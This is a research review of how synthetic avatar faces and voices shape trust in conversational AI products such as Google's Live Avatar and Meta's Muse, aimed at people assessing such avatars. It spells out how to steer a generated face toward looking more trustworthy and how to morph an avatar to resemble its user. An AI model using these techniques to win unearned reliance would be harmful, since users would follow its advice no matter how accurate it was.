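# How Synthetic Faces and Voices Affect Trust in Conversational AI

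## What it means for a face or voice to distort trust

An assistant is a conversational AI system that answers questions, gives advice or acts for a user. Many assistants now speak with a generated voice as well as replying in text, and some appear through an avatar, a visible face or body that usually moves as the assistant talks. People form first impressions of a stranger's character from a face or voice alone, often in under a second. Some studies find that people put more trust in faces and voices that are attractive, familiar or similar to their own. These qualities don't indicate whether an assistant's answers are correct, because a company can give the same face and voice to an accurate assistant or an inaccurate one.

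Two of the largest AI companies released speaking avatars in the autumn of 2026. On September 24, Google launched Live Avatar, which gives its Gemini models what *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) calls "near real-time visual presence". On November 5, Meta added voices and expressive avatars to Muse, a personal AI agent it had launched two months earlier. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can send email, book travel, fill out forms, make purchases and negotiate for its user. Someone talking to a Muse avatar may therefore be making a decision about money or a message to an employer, and misplaced trust can harm them.

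### Perceived trustworthiness, trust and reliability

Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy someone or something seems. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating, say from 1 to 7. Trust is willingness to rely on another at some risk, and it is measured by what people do, such as whether they send money or take advice. Reliability is how often the assistant is actually right and acts in the user's interest.

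Everyday talk about assistants often mixes up their manner with the quality of their advice. When Meta released the Muse avatars, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted that he had asked his Muse for advice on a sticky situation and found it "sage and calm as always" (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode with hundreds of voices*). The post was promotional and partly a joke. Wang's Muse is a white puppy in a green jacket, and the situation was a pretend summons from his boss for posting too many memes, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 explained in *能和Muse打视频电话了！网友整活，自建动态虚拟形象、让AI角色扮演* (2026). But "calm" describes the Muse's manner, and its advice (keep the jokes, add a disclaimer, stay off company time) would be equally good or bad in a nervous voice.

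In an invented example, two assistants run on the same model and give the same answers to the same 100 questions, 80 of them correct, but one has a friendlier face. Users rate the friendlier assistant 5.6 out of 7 and the plainer one 4.6, and they follow the friendlier one's answers 90 times out of 100 and the plainer one's 70 times. The assistants differ in perceived trustworthiness (the ratings) and trust (how often users follow the answers), but their reliability is identical. Ratings and behaviour need not change together. Users could have rated the friendlier assistant a full point higher and still followed both equally often.

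In this report, appearance distorts trust when it changes how much users rely on an assistant without any change in how reliable the assistant is. Ratings alone cannot show this distortion, because they do not measure reliance. Every appearance makes some impression, even a plain text window, so testers can only compare how much users rely on the same assistant with different appearances. A face that discourages users from following good advice distorts trust as much as one that persuades them to follow bad advice, although most people who have to approve a product worry more about the second case.

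A face that distorts trust does not necessarily harm users. Suppose that the users in the example would get 60 of the 100 questions right by themselves, and that they cannot tell the assistant's good answers from its bad ones. The friendlier face helps them, because they end up with 78 correct answers (72 from the advice they follow and 6 from their own judgment), compared with 74 with the plainer face. On a harder subject, where both assistants are right only 40 times in 100 and users alone would still get 60 right, the friendlier face leaves users with 42 correct answers and the plainer one with 46. The friendlier face increases reliance by the same amount in both cases, and whether this helps users depends on whether the assistant is more accurate than they are. Overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice or actions, rises with the friendlier face in both cases, from 14 wrong answers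 to 18 on the easier subject and from 42 to 54 on the harder one.

Appearance here means whatever can differ between two conversations with identical transcripts, including the face, voice, expressions and gestures, so a warm or flattering sentence doesn't count. One kind of appearance could in principle deserve the reliance it attracts. If an avatar frowned or hesitated only when the underlying model was likely to be wrong, users who heeded these signals would follow good advice more often and bad advice less. But having expressions doesn't show that an avatar works this way. In the press release that WebWire carried as *Give Your Muse a Voice*, Meta writes that the Muse avatar reacts while the user talks, "so you can tell it's following along". The release includes no measurement of whether the reactions differ when Muse has misunderstood. If the avatar nods either way, the nod makes the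 assistant look attentive but gives the user no information about whether it is.

### The trust game and the advice task

Researchers can measure trust with two kinds of experiment. The older kind comes from economics and includes the basic trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. Two players start with $10 each, and neither knows who the other is. The first player decides how much of the $10 to send to the second, and the experimenter triples that amount. The second player then decides how much to give back, if any.

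If the first player sends all $10, the second player receives $30 and has $40. If the second player then returns $20, both finish with $20, twice what they began with, but if the second player returns nothing, the first player loses everything. No contract or punishment protects the first player. A second player who cared only about money would keep it all, so a first player who expected that would send nothing. The amount sent is the measure of trust. To study appearance, experimenters show the first player a face or play a voice before the decision, then compare the amounts sent for different faces or voices.

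People risk no money when they rate a face, so they can call it trustworthy out of politeness, or because the question seems to invite it, and then decline to stake two dollars on it. The trust game measures whether they will risk money on that judgment. A known weakness is that people also send money because they are generous or enjoy gambling. Randomly assigning faces solves most of this problem because it spreads generous people and gamblers evenly across the faces.

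The trust game has a harder problem when the second player is an assistant. Software has no use for $30, so participants must believe that the assistant acts for someone who does, or that it follows some rule for sharing. Even then, the game measures a belief about goodwill. People who use an assistant to compare mortgages or check a symptom may worry about its goodwill, but they worry at least as much about its competence, which a sender in the trust game has no reason to consider.

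The advice task gets at competence. A participant faces a question with a right answer that the experimenter knows, such as which of two loans costs less over ten years. In many versions the participant answers alone first. The assistant then makes a recommendation, and the participant chooses whether to follow it. With a choice between options, the researcher counts how often people follow the recommendation, and in particular how often they switch to it from a different first answer. With a numerical question, the researcher can compute how far people moved:

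weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A participant who first guesses 200, hears the assistant recommend 300 and settles on 275 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Paying participants for correct answers makes relying on the advice a risk. Without payment, the task is closer to a survey question.

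In the advice task, the experimenter knows the right answers and can therefore count how often people followed the assistant when it was wrong. Ratings and the basic trust game can't provide that count, so the advice task is closer to the standard above. To measure distortion properly, an experiment also has to assign appearances at random and have the assistant make deliberate errors. Very hard questions can hide the effect of a face, because people who know little about a subject follow almost any advice, whoever gives it. Very easy questions can also hide the effect.

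Muse users already face something close to the advice task. Meta says that Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Each check is a recommendation that the user accepts or declines, with real consequences. The payment service that Muse uses reduces the risk of purchases by covering damaged or lost items and guaranteeing returns on eligible goods, but an email sent to the wrong person has no such protection. Meta also runs a separate program, the Sentinel, that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. When the Sentinel passes a decision to the user, the safeguard depends on the user's judgment, and a likeable avatar would weaken it if it made people quicker to say yes. No published test shows whether the Muse avatars have this effect.

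### How an assistant gets a face and a voice

A speaking avatar usually has three parts. A language model writes the words. A speech model turns them into sound and sets the pitch, accent, pace and tone. A video or graphics model then moves the face, matching the lips to the sound and adding expressions. In principle, a developer can replace any one part without changing the others. For example, the documentation of LiveAvatar (a separate product from Google's Live Avatar) describes a setup in which Google's Gemini handles the conversation, including speech input and output, while LiveAvatar renders the video. The face in that setup doesn't affect what the assistant knows, so replacing it would make the answers no better or worse.

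Muse joins the parts more tightly. Its voice model, Muse Realtime Voice, generates words and their delivery together, as IT之家 reported in *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子* (2026). A second model, Muse Realtime Avatar, uses the same data stream to generate expressions, lip shapes and body movements. 智东西, drawing on Meta's technical blog, adds that the stream consists of speech tokens, small units of encoded sound, which produce the audible voice and drive the picture. The video is vertical, at 448 by 768 pixels and 25 frames a second. By Meta's figures, the first sound and image arrive about 870 milliseconds after the user stops talking.

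When an avatar's words, face and voice come from separate components, a tester can keep the words fixed and change only the face or the voice. But if one model produces the words and manner together, changing the voice might also change the words, so the tester would have to compare transcripts before attributing any effect to the voice.

Google's Live Avatar also combines real-time video generation with speech models, and it can fetch data or complete a task in the background during a conversation. McNeal (2026), in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more*, gives the example of an avatar that checks a guest into a hotel while the guest talks about something else. The guest can see the avatar talking but can't see the background work that its reliability depends on.

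### Who chooses the appearance

The business that deploys an avatar may choose its face. Live Avatar, for example, is available only to subscribers of Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for businesses, and Google proposes it for customer service and interactive walkthroughs. The subscribers' customers, who will see the face, are unlikely to have had any say in it. The business has an obvious reason to prefer whichever face customers find most persuasive, and it may find that face through ordinary product testing without anyone intending to mislead.

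Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, gives users a lot of choice over its face and voice. At launch, they could name the agent, create an avatar for it and adjust how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The default avatar is a cartoon character called Jolly, which, as IT之家 notes, users can replace with a person, an animal or another character. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, talks to a figure called Agrippa in a white robe and laurel crown, and one early user chose the blue-haired anime character Rem. Users can also pick from hundreds of voice styles (Meta's examples are a New Yorker and a pirate) and switch at any time. Zuckerberg has said that they can describe the voice they want and adjust its speed and accent. They can use voice alone, show the avatar beside the conversation text or view it full screen.

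Users who choose an AI's appearance because they like it may be choosing the one that makes them least critical, and they have no easy way to notice. Some choices, such as a pirate voice, are probably harmless. But one of Meta's demonstrations shows how soon advice and action can follow the choice. A Muse in a cowboy hat plays a hiring manager, tells the user to open with the story of a coffee business they once started, and has instructions to email the recruiter afterwards to confirm the date.

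Finally, the system itself may choose a face or voice to suit each user. Parts of this already exist in a mild form. Google's avatars adjust their lip movements and expressions as they switch among 97 languages, and Muse's expressions follow the tone of the conversation, but the identity of the face stays the same in both. Muse also stores details about its users across conversations, which Meta says inform suggestions such as a dinner menu that respects the guests' diets. A product could use the same kind of memory to select a face if it also recorded which faces each user had tended to obey, and this would not require a new type of model.

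## Rating the first impression a synthetic face makes

Most of what psychologists know about faces and trust comes from ratings. In a typical study, people look at photographs of strangers one at a time and rate how trustworthy, competent or attractive each person looks. Such studies are cheap, and anyone assessing an avatar's face will probably start with one. But they measure perceived trustworthiness, which is different from trust.

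People form these impressions very quickly. In *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) ran five experiments, one each for attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. They showed people unfamiliar faces for as little as 100 milliseconds and compared their judgments with judgments made without a time limit. The two correlated highly, and longer exposures did not raise the correlation significantly. In their 2025 review *Face evaluation*, Todorov, Oh and colleagues put the time needed to judge trustworthiness a little higher, at 150 to 200 milliseconds, and the time needed to judge age at 50 milliseconds.

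People also form these impressions without meaning to. In one experiment the review describes, participants watched a cross in the middle of the screen for colour changes while faces appeared six times a second. Nobody had asked them to judge the faces, but their brain activity still responded when a face looked more or less trustworthy than the others. Someone who opens a Muse avatar for the first time will therefore have an impression of its face before hearing any advice.

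### Valence and dominance

The traits that people read into a face overlap heavily. *Neural mechanisms of social dominance* summarizes a 2008 study in which Nikolaas Oosterhof and Alexander Todorov asked participants to rate photographs of neutral faces from 1 to 9 on 15 measures, including "attractive", "weird", "mean" and "trustworthy". They then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the ratings on which the faces differ most, and then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible.

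Oosterhof and Todorov named the first sum valence, and it was high for faces that people rated well on nearly everything. The second, dominance, was high for faces that looked dominant and aggressive. According to *A data-driven study of Chinese participants' social judgments of Chinese faces*, psychologists usually take valence to reflect how approachable a stranger seems, and dominance to reflect the stranger's capacity to cause physical harm.

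Perceived trustworthiness is almost the same as valence, which is how positive an impression a face makes overall. Todorov and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.92 between the two across 11 world regions. A high trustworthiness rating is therefore weak evidence that people find a face honest in particular, and the same face will probably score well on likeability too.

Jones, DeBruine and colleagues (2021) collected the regional data for *To which world regions does the valence–dominance model of social perception apply?* by repeating the 2008 study with 11,570 participants in 41 countries. Using the original analysis, which forces the two dimensions to be uncorrelated, they found valence and dominance across the regions. When they used a method that allows the dimensions to correlate, the structure varied much more between regions. This matters less to someone who only wants a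 trustworthiness rating, because the regions' average ratings of the same faces were still similar, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Average ratings are also stable over time, with a correlation of 0.88 between two groups who rated the same faces more than ten years apart.

Individual raters agree far less than these figures suggest. By asking people to rate the same faces twice, researchers can set aside random inconsistency and divide the remaining variation in ratings into three parts: differences between faces that everyone sees, differences between generous and harsh raters, and each rater's own preferences for particular faces. Todorov and colleagues report that, for trustworthiness, the differences everyone sees account for less than 10% of the total.

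Average ratings can still be stable because private preferences cancel out. Suppose shared opinion contributes 10 units of variance and private preference contributes 40. Averaging 50 raters reduces the variance from private preference to 40/50, or 0.8 units, so shared opinion accounts for about 93% of the variance in the average. A company that picks the face with the best average rating may therefore gain little with any one user, because that user's private preferences, perhaps for faces that resemble their own or those of people they know, matter more than shared opinion.

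### The features that raise a rating

A face looks trustworthy largely because it resembles a happy face, even when its expression is neutral. Todorov's group found this with a model of face shape built from three-dimensional laser scans. They generated several hundred neutral faces at random, collected trustworthiness ratings, and worked out which changes in shape went with higher ratings. Exaggerating those changes made the faces begin to smile, while exaggerating the opposite changes made them look angry.

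Trustworthy-looking faces in the model were also more feminine and more baby-faced. Later versions added brightness, texture and colour, which mattered as much as shape. Attractiveness explains only part of perceived trustworthiness. In a version that raised perceived trustworthiness while holding attractiveness constant, the faces still changed from looking angry to looking happy.

In *Cultural and Visual Determinants of Avatar-Based Impression*, Zhang, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) examined which features of AI-generated faces predict trustworthiness. They asked 144 people in Japan and 144 in China to rate 24 faces as presenters of an emergency evacuation plan. Among the Chinese participants, large, horizontally wide eyes predicted trustworthiness most strongly, with a standardised coefficient of 0.79. A narrow, smiling mouth had about half that effect (0.38), and a wide, short face had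 no significant effect. The eyes were also the strongest predictor in Japan.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that smiles matter more to Chinese viewers, but their evidence for this is weaker for trustworthiness than for other impressions. Viewers in the two countries differed significantly over which faces looked relaxing and which suited an emergency, but not over which looked trustworthy. The faces were still and silent, and the researchers had picked the 24 from a set of 300 because their proportions were extreme, which probably makes each feature look more important than it would be among ordinary faces.

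*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) reports two meta-analyses of how accurately people judge real strangers' trustworthiness from their faces. Across faces, perceived and actual trustworthiness correlated at 0.14, so the ratings account for about 2% of the variation in actual trustworthiness. The second analysis, of how well individual perceivers did, found a correlation of 0.27, with better results for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty or financial reciprocity. Foo and colleagues think accuracy this modest is unlikely to be of practical use. These correlations are irrelevant to avatars because they depend on a link between a person's character and that person's own face.

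### Steering a generated face

Once researchers know which features raise a rating, they can build them into a face. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) did so in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, using StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One generates faces, the other is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and training continues until the second network can no longer do so. StyleGAN2 generates each face from an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and similar lists produce similar faces.

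The researchers generated about 10,000 faces and kept 1,004 that had no obvious faults. More than 4,000 online participants then made a total of 1,020,000 judgments, rating the faces on 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to trustworthiness. At least 30 people judged each face on each attribute.

For each attribute they then fitted a linear model, which predicts the average rating of a face from its embedding:

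predicted rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

Here z₁ to z₅₁₂ are the numbers in the embedding. Each weight is how much the predicted rating changes when its number rises by one. With 512 weights and only about 1,000 faces, an ordinary regression would fit chance patterns in the sample, so the researchers used a version that penalises large weights and tested it on faces left out of the fitting. For most attributes, the model explained between 50% and almost 80% of the variation in average ratings.

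The weights w₁ to w₅₁₂ form an arrow, w, in the space of embeddings. It points in the direction in which the predicted rating rises fastest, so moving a face along it achieves a given rise with the smallest change to the embedding:

z′ = z + b · w/|w|

Dividing w by its length, |w|, gives an arrow of length one, so b is the distance the face moves. The predicted rating rises by b times |w|, or falls if b is negative. Peterson and colleagues leave out the division, which changes the units of b but not the direction of the move. The generator then makes a new picture from z′.

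Suppose, for illustration, that an embedding has two numbers instead of 512, w₀ is 40, w is (3, 4) and the face's embedding is (1, 2). The face's predicted trustworthiness, on a scale from 1 to 100, is 40 + 3 + 8 = 51. The length of w is 5, so the arrow of length one is (0.6, 0.8). Moving the face by b = 2 along this arrow gives the embedding (2.2, 3.6) and a predicted rating of 40 + 6.6 + 14.4 = 61. The rating rises by 10, which is b times the length of w.

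Moving a face along the trustworthiness arrow also changes whatever raters associate with trustworthiness, including the smile, the direction of gaze and the femininity of the face. (The arrow for smartness sometimes adds glasses.) To hold a second attribute constant, the researchers subtract the part of the first arrow, s, that lies along the second arrow, t:

s − t · (s·t)/|t|²

If attractiveness in the example depended only on the second number, t would be (0, 1), and the subtraction would turn (3, 4) into (3, 0). According to the model, moving a face along the new arrow makes it look more trustworthy but no more attractive.

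The method also works on photographs of real people. A search program adjusts an embedding until the generator's picture closely resembles the photograph, and the face can then move along the arrow like any other. A company could alter an employee's photograph this way before turning it into an avatar.

Peterson and colleagues tested whether the changes affected new raters in 20 preregistered experiments with 1,000 participants. In each experiment, they used 50 faces, either synthetic or real, and set one attribute to the average level or to half a standard deviation above or below it. Ratings rose with the attribute's level for all ten attributes, including trustworthiness, except familiarity in real faces. The researchers, who are inventors on a related patent, warn that such subtle changes may be hard to detect.

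Later models predict the impressions of particular people. *Deep tensor factorization models of first impressions* (2022) describes a model that combines the picture with a language model's representation of the trait and demographic details of the rater. Todorov's group has fitted separate models to individual participants. A model based on someone's own ratings predicted their judgments of trustworthiness in new faces better than models based on other people's ratings did, but it was no better at predicting judgments of masculinity, on which people mostly agree.

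Todorov and colleagues point out that the method works with any statistically reliable measure, including response times and pupil dilation as well as ratings. In principle, a company could fit the weights to how often users accept an assistant's recommendations, and the arrow would then point towards faces whose recommendations users accept more often.

### Synthetic faces against real ones

Some studies find that people rate AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones even when nobody has steered them. The best-known is *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), which used 400 StyleGAN2 faces, varied in gender, age and race, and 400 matching photographs. In the first experiment, 315 participants sorted 128 of the images into real and synthetic with about 48% accuracy, no better than guessing. The Decoder, a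 technology news site, reported that another 219 participants, who had learned what faults to look for, reached 59%.

In the third experiment, 223 participants rated 128 of the faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Real faces averaged 4.48 and synthetic ones 4.82. Smiling raises such ratings, but it could not explain the gap, because about 66% of the real faces were smiling, compared with 59% of the synthetic ones.

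Those results are now mainly of historical interest because newer image generators use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. A group led by Alexis McGuire at Lancaster University that included Nightingale and Farid tested diffusion faces in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 participants judged whether each of 96 faces was real and were right 58.4% of the time. New participants then rated 96 faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Real faces averaged 4.03, GAN faces 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70.

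The gap between GAN and real faces, 0.33 points, is almost the same as the 0.34 points found in 2022, although ratings were lower overall this time. The gap between diffusion and real faces is twice as large, even though participants found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces. This counts against the explanation that people rate synthetic faces highly because they take them for photographs. McGuire suggests that judgments of realism and trustworthiness may depend on different psychological mechanisms.

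Nightingale and Farid had proposed another explanation, that synthetic faces tend to look more like the average face, which people tend to find trustworthy. Other work supports the first part of this. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites research suggesting that people see synthetic faces as more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones. The University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* describes a study in which people judged White AI faces to be human more often than real White faces, partly because the AI faces were better proportioned. The same was not true of faces of people of colour.

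There is also a plausible technical reason. StyleGAN2 has a setting that limits how far embeddings can be from the centre of the space, which makes the faces less varied but also less likely to contain faults. Peterson and colleagues set it to 0.75 for their faces. Faces near the centre should look more average. An assessor could test this explanation by generating the same faces at several settings and collecting ratings for each. For diffusion faces, averageness is still a guess, and smoother skin or more flattering light might explain the ratings just as well.

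A larger experiment found no such advantage. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed professional-looking headshots to 817 American adults. They took stock photographs of 12 people and generated a new portrait of each with Remini, a phone app that learns a person's appearance from several pictures. Participants saw either three real or three generated portraits, with a caption that credited either a photographer or an AI tool. The captions were assigned at random, so some were false.

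Participants rated each person from 1 to 9 on five adjectives: competent, trustworthy, honest, dependable and reliable. On average, the generated portraits scored 0.117 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.306). The AI caption did not significantly affect these ratings either. Participants did rate the generated portraits as slightly better photographs, and the AI caption reduced that rating.

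The experiment was large enough to detect an effect like Lancaster's. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.34 points on a nine-point scale. On that scale, the Lancaster gaps would be roughly 0.9 points for diffusion faces (0.67 on the original seven-point scale) and 0.44 for GAN faces. Both are outside the interval, although the conversion is rough because the two studies asked different questions.

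A more likely reason for the disagreement is that the studies compared different things. In the Lancaster study, the synthetic and real faces belonged to different people, so the gap in ratings includes the effect of every difference between a typical generated face and a typical photograph. Long and colleagues removed most of those differences by showing the same 12 people in both conditions and choosing generated portraits with a similar composition and expression. Each of Long's participants also saw only one kind of portrait, whereas Lancaster's participants rated a random mixture and could notice contrasts. The profile pictures also date from 2023, and image generators have improved greatly since then.

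The results suggest that people respond to features that generators happen to produce often, rather than to the fact that a face is synthetic. A company can get the same features by hiring the right model or photographer. *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust* supports this. It compared five sets of faces, one of them AI-generated, and found roughly equal trust scores for all but a set that looked untrustworthy. An assessor should therefore test the particular face in a product, because knowing that a face is AI-generated is a poor guide to how people will rate it, and results from photorealistic faces may not apply to a cartoon avatar.

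### When ratings predict behaviour

In the trust game, people send more money to partners whose faces look trustworthy. *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022) describes a version run in Zurich with real payments and no deception. First, 31 people decided how much they would return to someone who sent them 10 Swiss francs. Then 131 students saw a photograph of each person and chose whether to send that person the 10 francs.

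Seventy-five of the students saw morphs, images that blend two faces, instead of the original photographs. The researchers had shifted the shape of each face 30% of the way towards a computer-generated face that looked either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The trustworthy versions averaged a rating of 3.25 out of 7 and the untrustworthy ones 2.32. The odds that a student would send money were 2.7 times as high for the trustworthy version. For example, a student who sent money to 40 in 100 of the untrustworthy versions would send it to about 64 in 100 of the trustworthy ones.

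Students rated the faces after the game, so a correlation between ratings and money could arise because some gave high ratings to people they had already decided to trust. The manipulation avoids this problem because students could not influence which version of a face they saw.

Relying on faces did not help them earn more. Among the students who saw unaltered photographs, decisions to send money had no detectable relation to how much the partner returned. These students earned an average of 257 francs over 31 rounds (the experimenters paid out one round at random), compared with 260 for choosing at random and 310 for never sending anything. In a second study, 266 students were paid for accuracy in predicting the returns from the photographs, and they did no better.

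Information about a partner's past behavior greatly weakens the effect of the face. Constantin Rezlescu and colleagues (2012), in *Unfakeable facial configurations affect strategic choices in trust games*, found that players sent 42% more money to trustworthy-looking partners when they had only the face to go on. When players also had information about past behavior, the difference fell to 6%. Jaeger and colleagues cite later evidence that people keep relying on faces even when better information is available. In the experiments in *Are Rich People Perceived as More Trustworthy?*, a stranger's apparent social status changed how people used the face.

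An avatar's face may keep mattering even after people have used the assistant for a while if they don't find out when it was wrong. A player in a trust game can easily see a partner's record, but someone who takes an assistant's advice on a loan may never learn that another loan would have cost less. The 42% figure may be the better guide for such advice, although both figures come from games between people.

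### Choosing faces, scales and raters

Comparing an avatar with only one other face is not enough to rate it, because ratings vary from face to face. In the Zurich study, the average ratings of the 31 unaltered faces had a standard deviation of 0.44 on a seven-point scale. Two faces picked at random from such a set would differ by about half a point, which is more than the gap between GAN and real faces at Lancaster. With 12 different faces in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages would still have a standard error of about 0.18, and with 48 in each, it would be about 0.09. Showing the same people in both conditions, as Long and colleagues did, reduces the number of faces needed.

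The most useful comparison for a single deployed avatar is probably with other faces the company could have chosen. If the avatar scores higher than 48 of 50 plausible alternatives, the assessor has good reason to go on to a test of behaviour.

More raters per face make the average ratings more reliable, but they can't make up for too few faces. *Decoding the language of first impressions* used about ten raters per face for one trait and reports agreement between raters of 0.26 to 0.44, depending on the trait. If two typical raters correlate at 0.26, the averages of two groups of ten will correlate at about 0.78, and the averages of two groups of 30 at about 0.91, so 30 raters per face is a reasonable target. Peterson and colleagues also repeated 20 of each participant's 120 trials, which shows whether people give the same face the same rating twice.

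Researchers have used scales of 7, 9 and 100 points, but the wording of the question probably matters more than the number of points. "Trustworthy" can mean honest or competent, and ratings of the two don't always agree. In the study by Peterson and colleagues, where each participant rated only one attribute at a time, ratings of smartness and trustworthiness were almost unrelated (r = 0.02). In the profile-picture experiment, where the same people rated every adjective in turn, ratings of competence and integrity were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.97). Part of that correlation may come from people repeating their overall opinion of a face, so it is safer to have different people rate each trait.

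Raters should resemble the people who will use the product. About 70% of the participants behind the steering model were White, and most online samples of this kind are American. Zhang and colleagues found that Japanese participants rated the same faces higher than Chinese participants did, so scores from the two countries are not directly comparable. Raters should also see any label the product carries. In the profile-picture experiment, people who said they knew little about AI gave lower ratings to portraits with an AI caption, while those who said they knew a lot tended to give higher ones. That analysis was exploratory, but these opposite reactions may have offset each other in the average.

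An avatar's smile can easily make its ratings misleading. CCD's *Developing cognitive models of facial first impressions*, a summary of work at an Australian research centre, reports that the emotion in a photograph affects impressions as much as the person's identity does, while the camera angle had only a minor effect. If an assessor compares a smiling avatar with neutral faces, the difference in ratings may be entirely due to the smile. But testing the avatar with a neutral expression would understate its effect if it usually smiles at users. It makes sense to rate the avatar twice, once with the expression users see most and once with the same neutral expression as the comparison faces.

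Lighting causes a similar problem, because brightness and skin texture affect ratings as much as the shape of the face. Studio lighting will give an avatar an advantage over ordinary snapshots, regardless of its features. Backgrounds seem to matter less. In the steering study, whether a picture looked like it was taken outdoors was almost unrelated to the other ratings.

Age is harder to deal with, because youthful features raise perceived trustworthiness and the mix of ages in a set can change how traits correlate. In the steering study, which included children's faces, dominance and trustworthiness correlated at −0.81, compared with about −0.2 in earlier work. Smartness and attractiveness were unrelated, although earlier studies had found a strong link. When Peterson and colleagues restricted the age range, they found that age partly explained the missing link between smartness and attractiveness,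 but not the stronger correlation between dominance and trustworthiness. An assessor can avoid most of this problem by asking a separate group to guess each face's age and comparing the avatar only with faces that look within about ten years of it.

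## Testing for resemblance between the avatar's face and the user's

If people trust faces that look like their own, a company could gain a user's trust by making its avatar resemble that user. Average ratings would hide this effect of self-resemblance, because a face that resembles one user won't resemble most of the others. To test for it, an assessor has to compare how each participant responds to a face made partly from their own photograph and to one made partly from someone else's.

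The evidence that resemblance increases trust is mixed. In early experiments, people were more trusting of partners who looked like them, but a later experiment with more participants and faces found no effect. The few experiments with computer agents have mostly recorded users' impressions of the agent, which may not predict whether people rely on an assistant.

### How to make a self-resembling face

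Researchers usually morph a photograph of the participant with one of a stranger. They mark the same landmarks on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and scale the pictures so that the eyes line up. Finke, Larra and colleagues (2017), in *Startling similarity*, marked 213 points on each face. Software then moves every landmark part of the way from its place in the stranger's face to its place in the participant's, warps both photographs to fit, and mixes their colours. Shape and colour follow the same formula:

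morph = (1 − p) · stranger + p · self

Here p is the participant's share of the morph, from 0 to 1. If a corner of the mouth is 30 pixels from the middle of the stranger's face and 25 pixels from the middle of the participant's, it is 28 pixels from the middle of the morph when p = 0.4.

The participant's share of a morph, p, can differ between shape and colour. *Facial Resemblance Affects Behaviour and Attributions* (DeBruine, 2004) describes some morphs that took 40% of both from the participant, and others that took half their shape from the participant and all their colour from the stranger. Leaving out the participant's colour prevents a man's beard from appearing as a shadow on a woman's face.

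Morphing works badly when the user and the avatar differ in sex, because a blend of a man and a woman looks androgynous. DeBruine's solution was to take the difference between the participant and an average face of the same sex, and add part of that difference to another face:

transform = other face + p · (self − average face of the participant's sex)

If a man's nose is 4 pixels wider than the average man's, a transform with p = 0.5 widens the woman's nose by 2 pixels and leaves her face feminine. *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle* describes using the same method to give men's faces the features of female participants.

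Raising p makes a morph look more like the participant. At p = 0.4, each landmark has moved 40% of the way to its position in the participant's face, and at p = 1 the picture is the participant's own photograph. People also become more likely to notice the resemblance, but this depends heavily on whether they are looking for it. In *Trust in Me*, Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) showed people morphs of themselves and another person and asked which of the two each picture looked more like. The answers switched when the other person made up 46% to 49% of the picture, close to an even blend.

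People notice a resemblance much less when they aren't looking for themselves. *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* (Giang, Bell and Buchner, 2012) reports an experiment at the University of Düsseldorf in which only two of 66 students recognised themselves in morphs with p = 0.4. The researchers had made the resemblance harder to notice by removing scars and birthmarks and using only the participant's eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. A face with the user's hairstyle or glasses might be recognised at a lower value of p, so someone testing an avatar would have to pilot several values.

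### Partners who look like the player

DeBruine first tested self-resemblance in a 2002 study that used a version of the trust game. The first player could either end the game at once, which gave both players the same amount (from $2 to $5), or trust the second player, who then chose between an equal split and a selfish one.

| What the players do | First player receives | Second player receives |
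|---|---|---|
| First player ends the game | X | X |
| First player trusts, second is unselfish | X + $1 | X + $1 |
| First player trusts, second is selfish | X − $1 | X + $2 |

Participants saw a photograph of their supposed partner before each decision. Some faces were morphs of the participant, and others of a stranger. Eleven people saw morphs of shape and colour, and 13 saw morphs of shape alone. Everyone played first in half of the games and second in the rest.

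With both kinds of morph, participants more often trusted partners who resembled them. Resemblance had no detectable effect on how unselfishly participants behaved as the second player. DeBruine also showed the same pictures to a control group who resembled none of the faces. This group trusted both sets of faces about equally, so the self-resembling faces weren't just more trustworthy to everyone.

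The size of the effect on trust is very uncertain. Scienceverse's *Kinship and Prosocial Behaviour Postregistration*, a reanalysis of the original data, estimates that participants made between 0.02 and 0.98 more trusting choices with self-resembling partners, at 97.5% confidence. For unselfish choices, the interval is −0.51 to 0.43. Its upper end is close to the midpoint of the interval for trust, so resemblance may have made people somewhat more generous without the experiment detecting it. Because the reanalysis used the same participants, it isn't a replication, and there seems to be no preregistered replication of the experiment.

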